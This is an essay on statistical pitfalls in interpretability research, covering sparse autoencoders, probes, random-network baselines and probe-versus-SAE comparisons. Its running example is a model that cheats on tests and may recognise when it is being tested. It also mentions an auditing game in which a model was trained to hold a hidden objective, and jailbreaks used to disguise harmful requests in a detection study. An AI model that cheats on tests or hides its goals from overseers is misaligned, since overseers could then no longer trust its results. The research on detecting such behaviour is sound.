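*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts a famous example of this mistake from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of places it tested in the salmon's brain, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotional situations.

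The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076.

If the researcher accepts only p-values below the Bonferroni threshold, the chance of any false discovery is at most 5%. But real effects also become harder to find. Suppose one feature really is related to cheating, and its expected difference is four times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). It would pass the 0.001 threshold about 76% of the time, but the Bonferroni threshold only about 17% of the time.

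The researcher could instead keep the 0.001 threshold and retest only the features that passed, using fresh data. Of the 66 false discoveries, an average of 0.07 would pass again. If the second batch of data is as large as the first, the real feature would pass both tests about 58% of the time. Combining the two batches and applying the Bonferroni threshold would be more sensitive, finding the real feature about 76% of the time. But retesting on fresh data protects against choices nobody counted, because the fresh data played no part in them. For example, a researcher who tried five layers and four definitions of cheating has run 20 searches, or about 1.3 million tests, and may remember only the last search.

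Neither method removes a spurious signal such as multiple-choice layout, which will pass whenever it accompanies cheating in the data.

### Neurons with close substitutes

A search can also find a real signal but be misleading about where it is. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a small set of neurons both detects and influences hallucination in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it either always or never answered correctly. They then trained a logistic-regression probe on all 348,160 of its MLP neurons, with an L1 penalty that set nearly all the weights to zero. The neurons with non-zero weights were the "hallucination neurons". Nine of them detected hallucinations on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.811, and eight reached 0.974 on biomedical questions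 from BioASQ.

Broad recording can mislead because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Suppose neurons A and B have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 2. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, so it is 2 whether the probe uses A alone, B alone or both equally. Real neurons are only nearly identical, so which one keeps its weight depends on small chance differences in the data. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it is 4 if one neuron has all the weight but only 2 if each has a weight of 1. It therefore spreads the weight across both.

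Cavus and colleagues therefore checked whether each selected neuron had a close substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose correlation with it was above 0.7 or below -0.7. They repeated the selection on resampled data and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten neurons that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. They also counted how many of the selected neurons ranked just as highly with an L2 penalty.

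| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close substitute | Average overlap after resampling | Also top-ranked with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (repeat run) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The selected neurons are still informative. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets had four neurons in common, while two random selections would almost never share one. Silencing the nine TriviaQA neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and Cavus and colleagues did not see this effect with random neurons from the same layers. But if the selected neurons simply caused hallucination, silencing them should have raised accuracy. The evidence supports using these neurons to detect hallucination, but not the claim that hallucination is located in them, since a slightly different sample would have produced a different list.

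### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A broad recording can also produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with their weights replaced by random numbers. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the feature fired on highlighted words in new passages.

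In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared.

This control suggests where the interpretability comes from. An ordinary random network gives "cat" the same starting vector every time, and its layers preserve much of that structure. If an activation x is a sum of a few directions,

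x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + ….

The directions change, but the same few terms are active in the same amounts. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "cat" from the random network. The description "the word 'cat'" will predict the feature's activations very well, although the network has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations sparser, but did not settle which effect matters more.

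Heap and colleagues found a difference between the features that the scores did not show when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the activity was more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer.

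Other comparisons favour trained networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and a 2023 study in which interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. In their own results, the gap between trained and random models was wider for small models. They claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have learned more from a trained model than from a random one.

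### Dictionaries with random parts

Randomising the SAE instead of the model tests how much its own training contributes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, and measured

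explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations).

When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, explained variance was about 71%, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to find them. In the same setting, BatchTopK, a variant that picks the largest scores across a whole batch of activations, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions but still explained about 67% of the variance.

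They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder's directions never moved from their random starting points. In another, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they started. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could change only each feature's threshold and direction. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12:

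| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single feature as a detector | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model use each feature's description to predict whether the feature would fire on a passage. Guessing would be right half the time. The fully trained SAE's features scored 0.90 on average, and the best random baseline's scored 0.87.

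The detector scores are another case of multiple comparisons. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept such as a person's profession fairly well even if their directions are random.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The claim relies on different baselines for different measures. The causal editing score averages two tests. One checks whether an edit changes the intended fact (moving Paris to Japan, for example), and the other checks whether it leaves other facts alone (people in Paris still speak French). An edit that did nothing would fail the first test and pass the second, scoring about 0.5, so 0.554 is only slightly better than making no edit. In statistical tests covering several layers and models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in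 about two-thirds of the comparisons on each of the other two measures.

The near-random baseline can also learn more than its name suggests. Let r be a feature's random starting direction, and v a useful direction perpendicular to it. The rule allows the feature to move to 0.8r + 0.6v, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline's success is therefore weaker evidence against learned features than the results for directions that could not move.

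Even so, a new SAE's scores should count as evidence of learned structure only if it outperforms all three baselines. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### A random network as the null hypothesis

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with a random network into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the same method would give an equally strong result on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Suppose a researcher searches a trained network for the feature that best predicts cheating, then repeats the whole search on 99 randomised copies. If four of the copies produce a feature that does at least as well, then

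p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05.

Because each copy contributes its best feature, this test also accounts for the size of the search.

An example from Méloux and colleagues shows why correcting for multiple comparisons is not enough. They took activations from a randomised BERT for 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences. The correlations could be luck, like the apparent brain activity in the scan of a dead salmon. But the probe's accuracy probably reflects real information, which the correction would not remove, because a random network preserves traces of the words in a review. When Méloux and colleagues applied their test to probing, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

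A feature that fails this test may still matter. A trained model presumably uses the identity of the word "cat", even though an SAE can also find it in a random network. Failing the test means only that the score is not evidence of anything the model learned.

Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar", because a result can pass it and still be one of many equally good explanations. In statistics, a question is identifiable if the possible observations would single out one answer. "Which nine neurons carry the hallucination signal?" is a poor question by this standard if thousands of sets of nine would do almost equally well. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the range of explanations that fit, much as clinical researchers report a confidence interval. For the hallucination neurons, this would mean reporting groups of interchangeable neurons instead of a single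 list.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

SAEs have the same problem, since two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn quite different features if their random starting weights differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which two such SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that groups of unshared features largely span the same subspaces from run to run, and that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features may therefore be different descriptions of the same information.

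The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on, even when it reconstructs activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the large one, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the large one. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

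Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report more encouraging results. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, most pairs shared none and no pair shared more than 15%.

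Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory that activations are sums of fixed "atomic" features and that an SAE learns the most common ones first. The theory fits Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where SAEs recovered the common directions and missed the rare ones. It may not apply as well to activations recorded at every token of a language model. If it does, a feature for past-tense verbs is likely to reappear in the next run, but a feature for something as rare as test awareness is less likely to.

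### Gaps in a feature

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire in some cases where it applies because a more specific feature represents the general property instead. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Let (1, 0) be the direction for the initial S and (0, 1) the direction for everything else about "short", so the activation for "short" is (1, 1).

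| Dictionary | Features active on "short" | Sum of their activations | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| "Short" feature changed to (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, but the second needs fewer active features and a smaller total, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The S feature still fires on "sand" and "sun" but not on "short". Its description will be "words that begin with S", which omits the exception.

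The same process could keep a feature for tests from activating on prompts that name a well-known benchmark, because the benchmark has its own feature. A researcher who used the test feature as a detector would then miss some of the most obvious tests.

Training an SAE on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million. Peng and colleagues studied how dictionary size affects broad and narrow features in three hierarchies, including places and species. In some cases, the broad features faded as the dictionary grew and then returned at the largest sizes.

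### A few enormous activations

The weights in an attention head add up to one, so when a head has nothing useful to attend to, the weight still has to go somewhere. Many models handle this by producing a few enormous activation values at particular positions, often the first token, which attract the unneeded attention. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, these massive activations caused 70–99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction.

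This distorts explained variance. Let w be the share of variance along the dominant direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. Then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × (unexplained share of everything else).

In Qwen 2.5 7B, everything else accounts for only about 0.11% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs failed to explain 33% of that remainder, but this is only about 0.04% of the total variance, so by the standard measure they explained 99.96%.

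Massive activations also affect which features look important. Suppose an activation is (10, 0), with the first entry in the dominant direction. One feature with direction (1, 0) could reconstruct it. So could two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 8.33, because their second entries cancel. TopK SAE training doesn't favor the single feature as long as the pair fits within the limit on active features. But removing the first feature of the pair leaves (5, −6.67), which halves the first entry and makes the second large when it should be 0. This may make the model's predictions much worse, so the removed feature appears very important.

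Each training run divides up the dominant direction differently. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who starts with the most important features would therefore mostly be studying artifacts of one training run.

An L1 penalty on the feature activations discourages this because, in the example, the single feature needs an activation of 10 and the pair needs a total of 16.67. Adding the penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of its top 50 features that reappeared in other runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then reappeared.

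This fixes the ranking, but much of the general instability remains, since still only 44% to 68% of all features reappeared. The problem also varies by model. Delisle and Tan did not find it in the two Gemma 2 models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

### Labels that fit one corpus

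How a researcher describes a feature depends on the text they search for examples. In a 2021 study that Méloux and colleagues cite, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that individual neurons in BERT could seem to represent one simple concept when they were doing something more complicated. The sentences that most activated a neuron might share an obvious theme in one collection of text and a different one in another. Each collection contains only a small, narrow range of possible sentences, so its strongest examples can share a trait that has little to do with the neuron.

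Automatic scoring will miss this error if the test passages come from the same collection. In a corpus of student forums, the label "mentions of exams" might predict a feature's activations very well, even though the same feature activates on blood tests in medical records. Researchers can check a label by searching a second, unrelated corpus and by writing new examples that should and should not activate the feature.

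### Features of the data and features of the model

Some critics object more generally that a dictionary trained on one layer's activations describes patterns in those activations, which may differ from the units the model computes with.

Suppose the later layers of a model read from the residual stream whether a prompt is a test and whether it is in English or French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn four features (test, ordinary use, English and French), two of which would be active on every prompt. It could also learn one feature for each combination, such as "English test", with only one active at a time. If every property always has the same strength, both sets of features are the same size and rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second is sparser. Training would therefore favour features like "English test" and "French test", even though no later layer uses either. Finding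 this mistake requires looking at how later layers read the activations, because the activations alone don't show it.

Activations also contain structure that later layers may ignore, but an SAE has to represent it anyway. At the end of "The athlete that the managers like", for example, this could be the fact that "managers" is plural. A network might also use ten neurons to approximate x². Only one weighted sum of those neurons matters to the next layer, but an SAE has to describe everything the ten neurons do.

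One reply is that the first example assumes each property always has the same strength. If some prompts are strongly test-like and weakly English, and others the reverse, their activations point in different directions and a single "English test" feature cannot rebuild both. Peng and colleagues prove more generally that if activations are sums of a sparse set of atomic features, and these features occur in every combination with enough variation in strength, no dictionary of any size can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features. The problem would disappear under these conditions, but real text does not contain every combination and real SAEs are only approximate, so it may persist in practice.

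Ablation and steering can also reveal features that the model does not use. They are less useful for deciding whether "English test" is one of the model's own units, because removing it would change the model's behaviour on English tests either way. Transcoders capture more of the computation than SAEs do, but their training can also favour combined features such as this one, because these are sparser.

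For some purposes, the model's own units don't matter. For example, someone who wants to detect tests can add the activations of "English test" and "French test" together. Using the wrong units is a more serious problem for a researcher who wants to explain how the model reaches its answer, because the explanation may be much more complicated than the model's actual computation.

### A chip with every transistor recorded

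In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested what researchers can learn from a complete recording. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, and recorded all of them while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results.

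Disabling the transistors one at a time revealed some that only one of the games needed to run. Transistors in the chip perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although no transistor's function is to represent brightness. Searching the whole recording for common patterns recovered some real signals, including the chip's clock, but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

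A complete recording could still be enough with better methods or more varied behaviour. With a hundred other programs instead of just three games, researchers would probably have found that many of them needed the Donkey Kong transistor. Language-model researchers can test a feature on far more than three behaviours. But engineers understand the 6502 in terms of registers, adders and instructions because people designed it that way. Nobody has such a plan for a language model, so researchers have to discover its units and find another way to check them.

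## Do probes or broad recordings do better on the same task?

Researchers can test an SAE's dictionary without knowing the model's true units by comparing it with a probe on the same task. If the SAE's features match the concepts the model uses, a detector built from a few of them should need fewer labelled examples than a probe on the raw activations, and should be less likely to pick up spurious signals. Several groups have tested this prediction since 2025, and the probes have usually done better.

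### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, happy tweets and front-page headlines. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at layer 20, at the last token of each text, and ran them through SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each task they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They compared this regression with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

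Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE detectors to the available options improves results. To avoid crediting SAEs for chance results, they chose the detector that did best on validation data for each task, then scored it on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE detector did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. Adding options can lower test scores because a detector may do best on validation data by chance.

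Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs under harder conditions, varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0% to 50%. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE detectors often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

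One of those tasks was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. The feature did not fire on the French phrase at all, so its description was too broad.

These scores are also weak evidence of what SAEs learn, because the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues built scored nearly as well as trained ones on similar tasks.

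### Reading more than one token

Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so the detector could pick up information that was absent from the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too, on 60 of their tasks, and then gave the probes a similar ability. Their improved probe calculates

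score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where a = softmax(q · x₁, q · x₂, …).

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the vector q sets how much weight each token gets, and v scores the activations for the property.

| SAE detector reads | Probe reads | Tasks won by the SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2 |
| Highest activation in the prompt | Last token | 19.6 |
| Whichever does better on validation data | Whichever does better on validation data | 8.7 |

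More than half of the apparent gain came from comparing an SAE that could read the whole prompt with a probe that couldn't. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that this kind of thing happened repeatedly, with promising results for SAEs disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Weak baselines may not explain every favourable result elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the conflicting studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

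### Disguised harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They turned others into harmless prompts by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training.

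A linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

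To test whether the SAE was losing information, they trained another linear probe on its reconstructed activations. Its AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than that of the probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

This result and other groups' negative results led the DeepMind team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might do worse in this comparison. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they may not. "Harmful intent" might be a loose mixture of many concepts, as Smith and colleagues also suggest. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about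 detecting harmful intent, so failing at it counts against SAEs whatever the reason. That is a good argument for using the probe as a monitor, but it doesn't answer Marks's objection if the question is whether the features are real.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four sites in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B from the written descriptions of Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote training examples for each concept, and each supervised method received 144 of them, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

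For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore scores zero if it forces the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer that ignores the user's question.

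Difference of means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference of means on both tasks, and this result looks worse for them given that every concept on the list came from the description of an SAE feature.

However, those descriptions may be wrong, in which case the benchmark tests them as much as the features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Using that feature to steer a model towards scientific authors would probably fail.

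In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore labelled the features by comparing where each one fired with tags that people had already given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the closest matches that also seemed likely to affect the model's output. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all. The SAEs then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but did worse than prompting.

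Their result shows that these dictionaries contain good features for steering. It is less convincing as a comparison with fine-tuning, because they selected the concepts that suited the SAE best but took the LoRA score from AxBench's original list. Their method also needs labelled examples, so it loses one of the main advantages of an SAE.

### Why a probe has the advantage

A probe is trained with labels to find whatever separates the two groups, while an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features. Suppose an activation is (10, 0.5) for a test prompt and (10, −0.5) for an ordinary one. An SAE that reconstructs both as (10, 0) loses about 0.25% of the activation's squared length, but it erases the difference between the two kinds of prompt. A probe can ignore the first entry and read the second.

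An SAE calculates its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They could still make that information easier to use, which is why researchers hoped that SAEs would help when labels were scarce. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to train an SAE that keeps more of what later readouts need. On the same 113 tasks, detectors built from five of the new SAE's features had an average AUROC 0.004 lower than those from an ordinary SAE. The experiment used only one pair of SAEs, on the small model Pythia-160M.

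SAEs might also do worse because language models do not represent concepts as directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, removed that possibility by building artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions. They made some features correlated and arranged many in hierarchies, so that "golden retriever", for example, could be active only if "dog" was. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million of these activations.

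They scored each detector with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of detections that are correct and recall the share of real cases found. Linear probes averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Allowing more features to be active at once raised the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision.

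The probes' average covers the 4,096 most common true features, while the SAEs' average covers their own 4,096 features, each compared with the true feature it matches best. Missing a true feature entirely therefore doesn't lower an SAE's score, so the real gap in coverage is larger than the difference in scores. But the experiment shows that SAEs can fall short even when every concept is a direction, and that the labels in earlier studies were not the only problem.

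### Known and unknown concepts

In all these comparisons, the researcher names the concept beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is why SAEs lose. Detection and steering start with a named concept, and people already have good tools for acting on those. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find out which concept is relevant. It may be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the researcher did not already know that it was relevant.

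Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text, which Movva and others published in 2025. To learn what makes people click on news headlines, for example, a researcher trains an SAE on embeddings of thousands of headlines, selects the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. A description such as "mentions protests" becomes the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting word sequences, or selecting entries of the embeddings directly. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

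The method can work even if the features are unreliable. A feature that misses half of all protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still lead the researcher to the right hypothesis. People or a language model can then label new headlines for protests directly, without the SAE.

Peng, Movva and colleagues give another example from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. A model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported that. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit" at that position, but only after guessing what to look for.

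Their distinction explains most of the results so far, though they drew it after many of those results were known. They also accept that SAEs have started to do better on some tasks with known concepts.

Marks describes an intermediate case, in which a researcher knows which concept matters but has no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. In earlier work, Marks and others removed gender-related features from such a classifier without the gender labels that a probe would have needed. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Marks still thinks the approach could help with concepts that are harder to remove from the text.

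### Cheaper ways to discover things

While using SAEs, Smith and colleagues found by chance that one of the best features for separating harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They then removed this and other differences in format. The probe got an excellent score and beat the SAEs, but that score depends partly on the SAEs having revealed the problem in the data.

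Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience when classifying texts as written by a person or a chatbot. A feature with an AUROC of 0.82 fired mostly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the chatbot's texts ended with a full stop more often. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, but by then they knew what to look for. A fairer test would give each method to a different team that had not seen the answer.

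They also found that an SAE can reveal mistakes in the labels. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature matched the majority vote much more often than a probe did. The SAE had learned its feature without the labels, so it couldn't have learned their mistakes. But checking where the probe disagreed with the labels also exposed many of the errors.

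The 2025 auditing game tested discovery on a problem closer to AI safety. Marks and his colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and teams tried to find out what it was. SAEs seemed particularly good for this, but semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, later proved a good baseline. Marks mainly concludes that understanding a model's training data without interpretability tools is easier than he had realised. An investigator without access to the training data could not use this approach.

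Of these examples, the headline study has the best comparison between SAEs and methods that use fewer resources. The others show that SAEs can help people notice things, but not that SAEs use the fewest resources to do so.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

Probes and broad recordings can both fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in activations that represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

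Suppose there are three concepts in two dimensions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). Every training example contains either A and B or B and C. A difference-of-means probe for A has the direction A − C = (1.6, 0.8), and its cut-off is halfway between the two training scores.

| Concepts present | Activation | Probe score | Verdict with cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (training) | (1, 1) | 2.4 | A present |
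| B and C (training) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.8 | A absent |
| A and C (new) | (0.4, −0.8) | 0 | A absent |

The probe makes no errors in training but gets the new combination wrong. Another linear probe, which checks whether the first entry is positive, would get all three right, but nothing in the training data favored it. With many more concepts of varying strength, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination.

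Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Leaving out constant factors, they estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active concepts and a linear method needs about 20,000. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, but it learns from the combinations in its training data and applies the same quick calculation to every input. The proposed remedy is sparse coding, which solves a separate problem for each activation y. It looks for the list of concept strengths h that minimises

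½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|,

where the columns of W are the concepts' directions. In the example, only A and C can produce (0.4, −0.8) with positive strengths, so a method that knows the three directions and allows only positive strengths can identify them, even though it has never seen that pair.

In simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts, sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations. But nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so a practical method has to learn them. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding that learned the directions by alternating between h and W was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it was less accurate than the probe. Applying sparse coding to an SAE's dictionary did not help much either, because many of the SAE's directions were wrong.

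The improvement on a real model was small. Across eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. These datasets do not test new combinations of concepts, so it is still unclear whether the method works on the problem that motivated it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on artificial data also suggest caution, because SAEs that chose features through a more elaborate step-by-step search rebuilt activations best but recovered the true features poorly.

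### A broad search followed by a probe

A researcher can also use the two tools in sequence. Suppose a model cheated on 400 of 2,000 tests, and the researcher wants to know why. The researcher splits the tests into two halves with 200 cases of cheating in each, sets one half aside, and searches an SAE's features on the other.

One feature fires on 90 of the 200 tests where the model cheated and on 80 of the 800 where it did not. The passages that activate it most strongly mention deadlines. This is only a lead, since the researcher has searched thousands of features and may have misread the passages.

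The researcher now writes new prompts on many subjects, each in two versions, one with a deadline and one with a comparable sentence about something else. The researcher trains a probe on these pairs to detect deadlines, using no information about cheating. The researcher then checks the probe on held-out pairs and fixes its cut-off before running it on the 1,000 tests set aside at the start.

| Probe's verdict | Tests | Model cheated | Rate |
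|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 280 | 120 | 43% |
| No deadline | 720 | 80 | 11% |

The difference of 32 percentage points comes from a single test on fresh data and is about ten times its standard error. The probe may also detect deadlines that the feature missed, such as those in another language, if the training pairs included examples of them.

Tests with deadlines may also be harder, and the difficulty could explain the cheating. The researcher can check by removing the deadlines from some of the tests, leaving everything else the same, and rerunning the model. If it cheats just as often, the search and the probe have found a correlate of cheating, and the researcher has to look for another cause.

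## What do AI developers measure in practice?

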